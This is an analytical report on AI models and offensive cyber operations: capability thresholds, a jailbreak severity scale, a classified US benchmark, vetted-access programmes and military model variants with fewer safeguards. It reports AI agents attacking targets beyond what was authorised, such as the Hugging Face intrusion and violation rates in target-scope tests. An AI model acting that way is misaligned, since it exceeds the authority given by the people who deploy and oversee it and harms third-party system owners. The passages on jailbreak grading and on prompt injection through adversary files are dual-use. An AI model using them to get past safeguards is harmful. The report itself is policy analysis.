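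Kimi K3's results would not meet Meta's threshold, because the agencies tested it on a weakly defended network. The closed models that finished the same attack wouldn't meet it on that evidence either. A test can become too easy to separate the strongest models while still being too unrealistic to show that they have reached the threshold. The decision then depends on expert judgement. The Forum acknowledges that developers still have to decide for themselves what counts as "significant" or "meaningful" help, and that it remains unclear how test results translate into risk.

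The thresholds also focus mostly on weak attackers. The Forum notes that frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-resourced groups might use a model, even though these groups may be able to cause the most harm. Microsoft's framework is a partial exception because its "Critical" level includes a model that lets an expert with ample resources carry out new and effective attacks on hardened targets. Focusing on novices makes sense for a public product, where the main worry is how many new attackers it creates, but gives little guidance on a military variant, whose users are already experts.

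### Grading a jailbreak

Tests of safeguards under attack also need a severity scale, because a count of jailbreaks would give one that unblocks a single beginner's exercise the same weight as one that unblocks everything. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

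Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes. Capability gain is how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. Ease of weaponization is how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. Evaluators add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has already exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and assign CJS-0.

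Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in widely used logging software. Suppose that no other tool could find the flaw that month, but a jailbreak made a model find it. The capability gain would have been large. If the same jailbreak makes a model do the same thing today, the gain is zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

This scoring is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it is a flawed measure of danger because a jailbreak's score can fall as the overall risk rises. If a capable open-weight model comes out with no working filter, a jailbreak of Fable that unblocks the same tasks adds little, so its score should fall even though attackers would have more help than before. If the comparison includes what other deployed models will do, several developers could also each excuse a similar weakness by pointing to the others.

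The discoverability score may understate the risk from states. A technique scores low on that axis if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. That is reasonable for assessing large-scale crime, but an intelligence service can do months of specialist work and would have every reason to keep the result secret. Anthropic's evaluators could raise the final level in such a case, but only if they knew about the jailbreak.

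### The classified benchmark

The US government is setting its own threshold in secret. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. It also told them to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

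The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models.

The voluntary part of the framework begins only after the government has assessed the model. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a developer can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the designation. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA makes the decision with a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name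 only. That overstates the legal position, since the order bans compulsory licensing, but a company that hopes to sell to the government may not feel free to refuse.

The White House met the August 1 deadline for its AI framework but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). In September the government released 132 pages of records in response to a lawsuit by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found nearly everything of substance blacked out. The framework was still not public on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers.

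Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and questions built on unpublished flaws would reveal those flaws. It is harder to justify hiding the threshold at which a model becomes "covered". Tech Policy Press carried a proposal to keep the benchmarks classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers would at least know whether they were under review. The NSA would give up very little by publishing such a screen.

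Open-weight models are the largest omission. The White House told major developers in August that the testing programme would not include them, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Testing before release matters most for these models, because the developer can't add a filter to copies that other people run. But the strongest ones are Chinese, and a scheme that relies on companies wanting the US government's goodwill would have little influence over their developers.

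In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. US Senator Ted Budd objected in his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026) that open findings help other researchers, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. The pause can't have been total, because the assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out after it. But both were about Chinese models, with American ones as the comparison, so the public may now learn more from the US government about what Chinese models can do than about the American models that its own agencies use.

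### Who tests a military variant

The NSA decides which models are dangerous enough to count as covered, and it also wants to use them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", Defense One reported. The NSA was already trying out versions of Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

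The agency surely has the expertise to run such tests, and few other bodies could run them on classified networks. But an agency that wants a more capable model has less reason to focus on how the model might misbehave. Kosiba said people would check the agency's use of AI for compliance with surveillance law and internal rules. Those checks cover how staff use a model and what it produces, so they don't replace an independent test of the model before anyone relies on it.

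The June order doesn't require anyone to test whether a variant with fewer safeguards stays within its orders. Its benchmark measures cyber capability, and its 30 days of access apply to models that a developer plans to release to other partners. An armed force might run such a test privately, alongside any legal review of a new weapon, but the public would have no way to know. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute similarly said "we wouldn't know" when discussing harmful capabilities in models that governments use.

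The test would also need redesigning, because CyberDualEval counts every exploit as risky. Many of those exploits would be legitimate for a unit with lawful orders, and if all of them were, no risky requests would remain from which to calculate a refusal rate. Testers would need requests that the variant ought to decline even from its authorised user, such as the same exploit aimed at a hospital outside the mission. An outside laboratory could write generic cases, but it would need to know what missions the unit carries out to write realistic ones.

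The main suspect in attacks on a civilian model's safeguards is the user. A military agent working inside an adversary's network will also read files that the adversary controls, and some may contain text meant to mislead it. Budd's letter mentions this technique, known as prompt injection, as something state actors could use against American systems. A test that only checks whether users can talk the model into breaking its rules would miss these attacks.

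Outsiders can still learn about a military variant by testing the civilian model. If the two have the same weights, as Mythos 5 and Fable 5 do, capability tests run without the filters apply to both. If the armed force has trained the model further on its own operations, those results are only a rough guide, and the variant is probably stronger at the tasks it was trained on. Refusal tests are a much less reliable guide to the variant, because nearly all the refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded from closed models came from filters outside the weights, and a military customer may get the model without them.

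## Access control: the same request from different people

Fable's classifiers filter requests by content, so they block a network administrator who wants to check a patched mail server. With access control, the decision depends on who sends the request and what authority that person has over the system. If the developer already knows that the customer runs the mail server, the same request can be allowed.

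The developer checks a customer before the work starts, then relaxes the filters on that customer's account. OpenAI calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber, and Anthropic calls its the Cyber Verification Program.

### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels of access. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with looser filters for work such as sorting vulnerability reports, analyzing malware and checking patches. At the top level, OpenAI offered a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in a limited preview for penetration testing and similar work.

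The company illustrated the levels with two requests. The first is for a proof of concept, including the exploit, for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. At the default level, the user gets a warning or a refusal, perhaps with a safer alternative, such as a program that checks which version is installed. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit, builds a vulnerable practice server to run it against, and documents both.

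The second request is to try the exploit on a live website by running a harmless command there. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declines and offers to help check systems that the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to attack the given address and record the response. It reports that it broke into a practice server to confirm that the program works.

Neither user says who they are or whether anyone has agreed to a test, so the different answers come entirely from the level of access. Honest users therefore avoid the penalty that Campbell and colleagues found for mentioning authorisation, but nothing in the second conversation shows that the website's owner has consented.

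The middle level still blocks credential theft, stealth, persistence, malware deployment and the exploitation of third-party systems. These make up most of an offensive cyber operation, so the middle level is poorly suited to running one. It may still help with part of the operation, because an exploit that works on a practice server will often work on a real server with the same flaw, and the user can run it there without the model.

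### Permission and skill

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. Customers who moved up an access level got fewer refusals but little added skill.

They still met many refusals. In August the company reorganised the scheme as Daybreak, with a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for offensive testing. It also released GPT-5.6-Cyber to Red customers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model carried out advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack.

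| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The figures measure willingness to respond, and the requests are far more aggressive than a typical defender's. Blue access added only half a point, although OpenAI says it removes the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the remaining refusals must come from the model's own training. CyberDualEval recorded only filter refusals from this model, but removing the filters can expose refusals by the model itself. A military customer who wanted those requests answered would need a differently trained model as well as an unfiltered account.

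The newer specialised models add some skill, but much of the difference between them and the general models is still in what users are permitted to do with them. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, apparently because its reports were sometimes less detailed. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which is based on its general model GPT-6 Astra, and says it beats Astra on most cyber tasks. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps.

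### Project Glasswing and access to Mythos

In April, Anthropic launched *Project Glasswing* (2026), which gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could search their own software for flaws. A week later, OpenAI was planning to give thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams access to its own model, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The two models were not equivalent, since Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release.

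Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and a week later members could upgrade to Mythos 5. Vetted security teams outside Glasswing had a separate programme, which relaxed the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with a single three-tier programme (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

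Anthropic's 30-day retention rule applies to Mythos customers too. The company promises not to train models on the stored traffic and to log every time a person looks at it. Retention matters more here than on a public model because fewer of an approved customer's requests are blocked, so the developer relies more on noticing misuse afterwards. However, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, eligible customers in the verification programme with an existing agreement that nothing would be stored can keep that exemption for now. Anthropic plans to replace such exemptions with automated monitoring of data that stays in the customer's own storage.

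### Who can get in now

By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both published detailed entry rules. The table combines Anthropic's three tiers with OpenAI's two, and lists GPT-6 Cyber separately because access to it requires separate approval.

| Access | Who can apply | Work it is meant for | Checks and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Identity or business verification |
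| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Evidence of professional testing; up to 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | In-depth review with the US government; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking patches | Identity check and a physical security key for individuals; review of organisations |
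| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | Separate approval and a company-wide sign-in system |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | Advanced vulnerability research | Approval for this model; by default, programs can reach it only from approved network addresses |

Every Anthropic tier now includes Mythos, with safeguards adjusted to the tier. An independent researcher who passes an identity check can therefore use the successor to the model that only about 50 organisations had in April, though not for the offensive work that the higher tiers allow. OpenAI is stricter with its strongest general models, Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, keeping standard safeguards for Blue customers and relaxing them only for Red.

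Public figures give only a rough idea of how many people this covers. Glasswing had about 200 members in June. They moved to Specialized Access without a new application, according to a South Korean news report (정, 2026, *앤트로픽, AI 보안검증 확대⋯전력망·금융망까지*). If each member filled one allotment of 25 places, about 5,000 people would have Anthropic's highest level of access. The lower tiers could hold many more. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, and says high demand is pushing Red Team Access reviews past their two-week target.

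### What verification can establish

To know that a request for an attack is legitimate, a developer would have to verify who the user is, which organisation they work for, which system they want to attack, and whether someone with authority over that system has agreed.

Identity is the easiest to verify. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. These checks establish with fair confidence that a particular person opened the account, and they give investigators a name if something goes wrong.

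A developer can also check an organisation quite well. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check through Persona, an identity verification company, followed by OpenAI's own review. Anthropic wants evidence that it can confirm in a public registry or certification directory. An established testing firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without either needs a year of business registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work. But Anthropic accepts applicants' own attestations that they run background checks on their staff and control their devices.

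Checking a customer's right to attack a target is harder than checking who the customer is. A developer can often read the target's address in the request, but Jones and colleagues warned that an address alone can mislead. A customer could prove control of a website by placing a code on it, as companies that issue web security certificates already require. Neither company's application guide requires this. The method would suit public websites but would be awkward for internal networks and industrial equipment. OpenAI's list of approved addresses for GPT-6 Cyber limits which networks can send requests, but not which networks the model can attack.

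Authority is the hardest of the four to check, because it usually rests on a private agreement between a client and a tester. When in-house and government teams apply to Anthropic, they confirm that they get advance approval for each test, but most of the tests don't exist yet. OpenAI makes users responsible for staying within their approved scope. A developer could demand the signed agreement and call the client, but this would be slow for thousands of tests, and many clients would not want an AI company to know which of their systems they were worried about. For now, developers mostly rely on users' promises that they have authority, which make it easier to punish people who lie but do little to stop them.

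Authorised users also need an agent that attacks only the targets they have permission to attack. After its own agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher has authorised. It then gave the model a difficult task on a network containing other services that were deliberately easy to break into, and counted any attack on those services as a violation. Riley reports that, without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed a violation in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With instructions, OpenAI saw no violations. This is a large improvement, although OpenAI ran the test itself. But the user decides which targets count as authorised, so if a criminal listed a victim's server, this training would only keep the agent from attacking other servers.

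### Four hard cases

Suppose a penetration tester at an accredited firm also works for a ransomware gang. Their application for access would contain nothing false. If the tester attacks a victim through the model, the developer has a record and might notice that no client owns the target. A careful tester would avoid this by asking the model for an exploit against a practice copy of the victim's software, then attacking the victim without the model. The developer would see only ordinary professional work. Vetting should greatly reduce the number of criminals with access, but it cannot catch someone with real credentials who commits crimes where the developer can't see them.

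Both companies are better prepared for a stolen account. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough to sign in. For Defense Access, Anthropic already accepts software credentials only if they expire within seven days, and it will stop accepting them on December 15. These rules should stop many thefts. They help much less if an intruder takes over an approved employee's computer after sign-in, because the requests then come from the right account on the right network. Security firms are attractive targets for this kind of intrusion. The remaining protection is monitoring, which is weaker for customers whose traffic Anthropic doesn't keep.

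A defence contractor may do several kinds of work that the access programmes treat differently. Defense Access or Daybreak Blue covers protecting its own network. Red Team Access explicitly covers developing offensive tools to test its own systems, but it does not cover supplying an exploit to an armed force. Anthropic's approval covers internal use by default, and each service or product for a customer needs its own permission. OpenAI likewise bars Daybreak customers from extending their access to third parties. However, once the contractor has an exploit, the AI developer has no technical way to stop the contractor from sharing it.

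An allied government's cyber unit is probably the easiest of these users to identify, since one government can vouch for another. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access to Mythos Preview. Such bodies have large networks of their own to defend, and Glasswing was built for defense.

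The same government may also want to break into an adversary's network. Even if it proves its identity, it lacks the network owner's permission, as does any military unit on such a mission. In May, the filters at OpenAI's middle access level were supposed to stop such an attack. At the top level, the barrier was mostly contractual. GPT-5.5-Cyber would attack a live address, and either a hired tester or an intelligence service could have used the same program.

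An allied unit would have its own reasons to hesitate. It would be sending details of its targets to an American company that may store them for 30 days. Its access would also depend on the US government, which reviews applications for Anthropic's top tier and has restricted Mythos 5 by nationality once. A unit planning a secret operation would much rather run a model on its own machines.

### Small defenders, gatekeepers and the head start

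Trusted access favours organisations that can document who they are. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that trusted access protects companies that can afford expensive compliance contracts, while the open-source projects their products depend on have no such budgets. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks says that a capability held by only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

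Since the summer, the companies have responded by widening access. Individuals, including open-source maintainers, can apply for Defense Access and Daybreak Blue. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks, nonprofits and others. Both companies also reach smaller organisations through security products. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that, in one of Anthropic's products, Mythos returns only limited results, such as a flaw or a suggested patch, and rejects requests to carry out an attack.

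Restricting the output is probably the best answer for a small organisation that mainly needs its software repaired. The developer then has to trust the user less, but the service still has to check whose code it is scanning, because a report of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker. The complaint remains strong for independent penetration testers, who do offensive work for a living. Neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tier, and Anthropic's route for small firms requires at least two certified testers.

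A more political objection is that two companies now help decide who can compete in cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Both companies also sell security tools, so some applicants are potential competitors.

The published criteria are clearly better than private lobbying, and OpenAI states that no contract or purchase guarantees access. A rejected applicant can also try another developer, since Google too gave vetted defenders first access to a new model in September. But the developers still have much discretion. OpenAI considers how far an applicant could strengthen the wider security community, which is a reasonable aim but a vague criterion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that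 violates its policies. It lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, but its guide mentions no independent appeal. A government's decision would have more democratic authority, though the NSA's secret benchmark suggests the reasons might be no easier to see.

Finally, the head start that restricted access gives defenders may not last. O'Shei accepts that it is welcome, but points out that everyone else must still cope when equivalent models become widely available. A short lead can have lasting value, because the flaws that defenders fix during it stay fixed. 정 reports that Glasswing found more than 129,000 flaws between April and July, about 33,000 of them high-risk. An early campaign with GPT-6 Cyber found 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, has already released fixes for many of them.

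Those counts measure discovery, but software is protected only once someone writes a patch and its operators install it. Anthropic conceded in October that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. A browser can update itself within days, but a water company that must schedule a shutdown to change its control software may still be exposed when the head start runs out.

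## How military variants are built, and who sets their limits

A military unit that wants to break into an adversary's network can't get help through Anthropic's verification programme, because the programme requires approval from someone with authority over the target. The unit needs either a separate deal with a developer or a model of its own.

A state can get a military variant of an AI model in four ways. The developer can remove some of the filters around the model without changing its weights, train the model further so that it refuses less, or supply its ordinary product under a contract that permits more. The state can also alter an open-weight model itself without asking anyone. It can combine these methods. They differ most in who can later tighten the limits, since a developer can change filters on its own servers overnight but has no control over a copy that the state holds.

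### The same weights with fewer filters

Mythos 5 is the best-documented case, since it has the same weights as Fable 5 and parts of the NSA have used it. DiMolfetta reports, citing a US official, that the agency's red teams, which look for weaknesses by attacking US networks with permission, got Mythos through Project Glasswing. For that work, the NSA had the same product that private defenders in the programme were using for much the same purpose, rather than a special military model.

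That testing led to an alarming claim in June, when Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The official said Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was an authorised exercise on internal networks. By that account there was no runaway attack, but it remains unclear how well the model performed.

Removing filters is quick and needs no new training, and the customer benefits whenever the developer improves the public model. But it does not affect refusals that the model learned in training, which account for most of the refusals Daybreak Blue customers still encountered with GPT-5.6 Sol.

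OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, claims that other laboratories "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies in national security work. It doesn't name the laboratories or give evidence, and OpenAI was defending its own deal at the time, so the claim deserves some caution.

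### Training a model to refuse less

If a model's refusals are in its weights, the developer has to change the weights by training the model further until it answers requests it used to decline. OpenAI did this commercially with GPT-5.5-Cyber. A version for the armed forces would need different rules about targets, and there is less public evidence of one.

An Anthropic representative told Gizmodo that the company developed Claude Gov, its government product, specifically for the intelligence community. The representative said it has a "High" authorisation under the federal programme for approving cloud services, so agencies can use it for sensitive government work. That authorisation concerns the security of the service, not how often the model refuses. Gizmodo's other source said that agencies use Claude for national security purposes including cybersecurity, which could mean anything from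 reading logs to planning an intrusion. These accounts document Claude Gov as a military and intelligence variant, but they don't show that it was trained to help with attacks.

The most explicit text about refusals comes from a contract document whose status OpenAI and the Pentagon dispute. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, published in September 2026, describes files the site obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One file, version "P00003" of a contract, expands a prototype deal from 2025 worth up to $200 million over two years. OpenAI's required deliverables include testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". The document defines these models as "designed for national security use cases" and says they "have minimal refusal rates".

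OpenAI says it never agreed to this. Its spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase appears in no active contract with the company.

The government's handling of the document made those denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard the confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing", promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version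 and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

On February 6, OpenAI and the government both signed a document indicating that OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003. The released text may be a draft, in which case the signatures refer to a different text with the same number. The version that OpenAI signed on February 27, for use on classified networks, still contains the heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it. So the executed contract seems to provide for mission models of some kind, but outsiders don't know how it defines them.

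OpenAI itself attributes the wording to the Pentagon, so the Pentagon probably wanted a model that rarely refused. Whether it got one is unknown. Publishing the final clause would settle the matter, but neither party has done so.

The document also doesn't mention offensive cyber work or describe any of the requests that the model should stop refusing. Many of those requests could be harmless. An analyst who wants a summary of a report on chemical weapons, for example, may trigger a civilian model's safeguards, as the student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' study did when they wrote "exploit".

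"Minimal refusal rates" is still a poor specification because it doesn't distinguish mistaken refusals from correct ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a civilian model refuses 100 of an agency's 1,000 requests. Ninety of those refusals are mistakes, and ten are correct because a model should decline those requests even from an authorised user, such as a request to attack a hospital outside the mission. A retrained model with a refusal rate of 1% might refuse exactly those ten requests, or it might refuse ten harmless ones and carry out all the dangerous ones. In either case, a developer told to minimise the rate further could do so only by removing the remaining refusals. A useful contract would list the refusals that the customer wants to keep.

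Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably refers to "little or no safeguards on the model being used". She may be right, but her reading goes further than the text. A model that seldom refuses could still run under outside monitoring or with strict limits on which networks it can reach.

### Ordinary software under different terms

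A developer can create a military variant by contract, without any technical change, by permitting a government to do things it forbids everyone else. Anthropic reserves the right to do this in its usage policy. Without such an exception, the policy would rule out most offensive cyber operations, because it prohibits malware, denial-of-service attacks, tools for intercepting communications without the system owner's permission, hidden access tools planted in firmware, and interference with military bases.

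Under a December 2025 version of Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy*, the company might allow "carefully selected government entities" to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis. Its bans on disinformation, weapons, censorship, domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations" still applied to governments. The company considered an agency's legal powers, the safeguards against misuse and mistakes, the agency's willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how much independent and democratic oversight it was under.

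The page never defines "malicious". The word could refer to the purpose of an operation, in which case the ban covers crime and aggression but not lawful operations by a democratic state. It could also refer to the technique, in which case breaking into a foreign ministry is malicious no matter who does it. In addition, the exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, one of the lower levels in Anthropic's system for matching safeguards to a model's dangers. The page is therefore weak evidence about what the company later permitted with Mythos.

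OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which the company described on February 28, changes the terms but keeps the company's safeguards. The department may use OpenAI's systems "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It relies on four arrangements to enforce them:

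- The models run only in the cloud, not on drones or other equipment in the field.
- OpenAI runs its own safety system, including classifiers that it can update, and keeps "full discretion" over it.
- OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay involved.
- OpenAI may end the contract if the government breaks the terms.

The company said it was not supplying models with "guardrails off" or without safety training. If that remains true, Pentagon users get a more permissive contract, but a filter may still block them.

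After criticism that the terms of their agreement were vague, OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording on March 2 that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial brokers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week had only raised further questions about how far the company would go along with the government.

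The published clauses are weaker than OpenAI's summary of them. The summary rules out directing autonomous weapons, while the contract rules it out only where law, regulation or the department's own policy requires human control. OpenAI also says the agreement holds the department to present standards even if the law changes. The published clauses cite a 2023 directive by its date, but none clearly holds the department to the law as it stood at signing. The Intercept concluded in September that the deal ultimately allows any use the government considers legal. That is close to right about the wording, but it underrates the safety system, which gives OpenAI a practical veto as long as the company runs the system and is willing to use it against an important customer.

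None of the three red lines concerns hacking. A lawful operation to disable an enemy's servers would fall under "all lawful purposes", so only OpenAI's filters might stop it. The exclusion of intelligence agencies covers the NSA but does not obviously cover US Cyber Command, which is a military command.

The table sets these terms beside those of a contract that Anthropic was negotiating with the NSA in May.

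| Subject | OpenAI and the Pentagon, February and March 2026 | Anthropic and the NSA, as reported in May 2026 | Anthropic's government exceptions, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful purposes | No "any lawful use" clause | Adjusted to the agency's mission and legal powers |
| Americans' data | No intentional domestic surveillance | The model may not process it | Domestic surveillance remains banned |
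| Weapons | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where rules require human control | Not reported | Design and use remain banned |
| Attacks on networks | Not a red line | Not reported | "Malicious cyber operations" remain banned |

### A model that the state adapts itself

An armed force that starts from an open-weight model needs nobody's permission to adapt it. It can train the model to stop refusing requests, add records of its own operations to the training data, and run the modified model on an isolated network. No company can then withdraw the model, read the traffic or learn which targets the force is interested in.

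Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, then Cyber Command's chief AI officer, told Axios in April that the command was building systems that could switch models in case its operators wanted "an open-source made-in-China model or something very boutique". He also said that "if we train a model to go hack an entire country", planners would know in advance about hospitals and schools. These remarks show that the command was thinking about models it would train or adapt itself, but they don't establish that it has used one in an operation.

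China's armed forces are well placed to do the same, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But American officials have mostly offered evidence of misuse of civilian models, not of military variants. Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, told a House committee in April that hostile groups in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using AI in cyber operations. The testimony cited a Google report that such groups used Gemini, a hosted American product, at every stage of an operation. This suggests, as the GTG-1002 campaign did, that a state can get some help with its operations without building a military variant.

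The main drawback of adapting an open-weight model in 2026 was its weaker hacking ability, as Kimi K3's failure to complete a full exploit in the joint British and American test suggests. Further training could narrow the gap with hosted models, but only the state would then be in a position to find out whether its model hits the wrong target, whereas the developer of a hosted model has a record of its use and a reason to check for such errors.

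### What the NSA and Cyber Command are known to use

Reports about AI in the Pentagon often group together tools that have little in common. GenAI.mil gives the department's staff general-purpose AI assistants for everyday work. It is not a hacking system, and the number of people who use it doesn't show what cyber units do. In 2025 OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic all agreed to develop military prototypes for purposes that included logistics and intelligence as well as "warfighting". Google later signed a deal for classified use of Gemini, according to Axios. These larger contracts also don't show that anyone has attacked a network with those companies' models.

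More is known about the NSA, though most of it comes from unnamed sources. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the agency was using Mythos Preview, and one source said use of the model was spreading within the Defense Department. It was unclear how the agency was using it, but other organisations with access were mainly scanning their own systems for flaws.

In May, the New York Times reported that Anthropic and the NSA were finalising a contract, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved the arrangement. One reason was that intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's latest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, while Anthropic's Mythos also ran on older chips. That reportedly made Mythos the only quick option for the NSA's classified networks.

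The strongest claim about offence is that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. The Financial Times reported this in June, and *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) summarises the report. Two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. The newspaper could not establish whether the engineers took part in live operations or only customised the model and set it up.

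The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds "against China and Iran", but the text says only that Mythos "could be used" to break into networks there. The reports support the conclusion that the NSA wanted Mythos for offence and had Anthropic's help in adapting it, but they don't identify an operation in which the model broke into a foreign system. Adapting it might have meant connecting it to the agency's tools, or training it further, which would make the NSA's version a different model from the one that Glasswing members had.

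The Financial Times report is more believable because the NSA's deputy director later told Defense One that the agency was testing how well Mythos could find weaknesses in adversaries' networks. This doesn't prove an intrusion, because finding a weakness is an early step in an attack but also helps an agency warn its allies about what an adversary can see.

If the reports are accurate, they are hard to reconcile with a broad reading of Anthropic's ban on malicious cyber operations. Perhaps the company doesn't regard lawful NSA operations as malicious, or the NSA contract has its own terms. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic sees no conflict with its values because its demands to the Pentagon concerned the protection of Americans. This is plausible, because neither of the limits Anthropic demanded would stop the NSA from hacking a foreign government.

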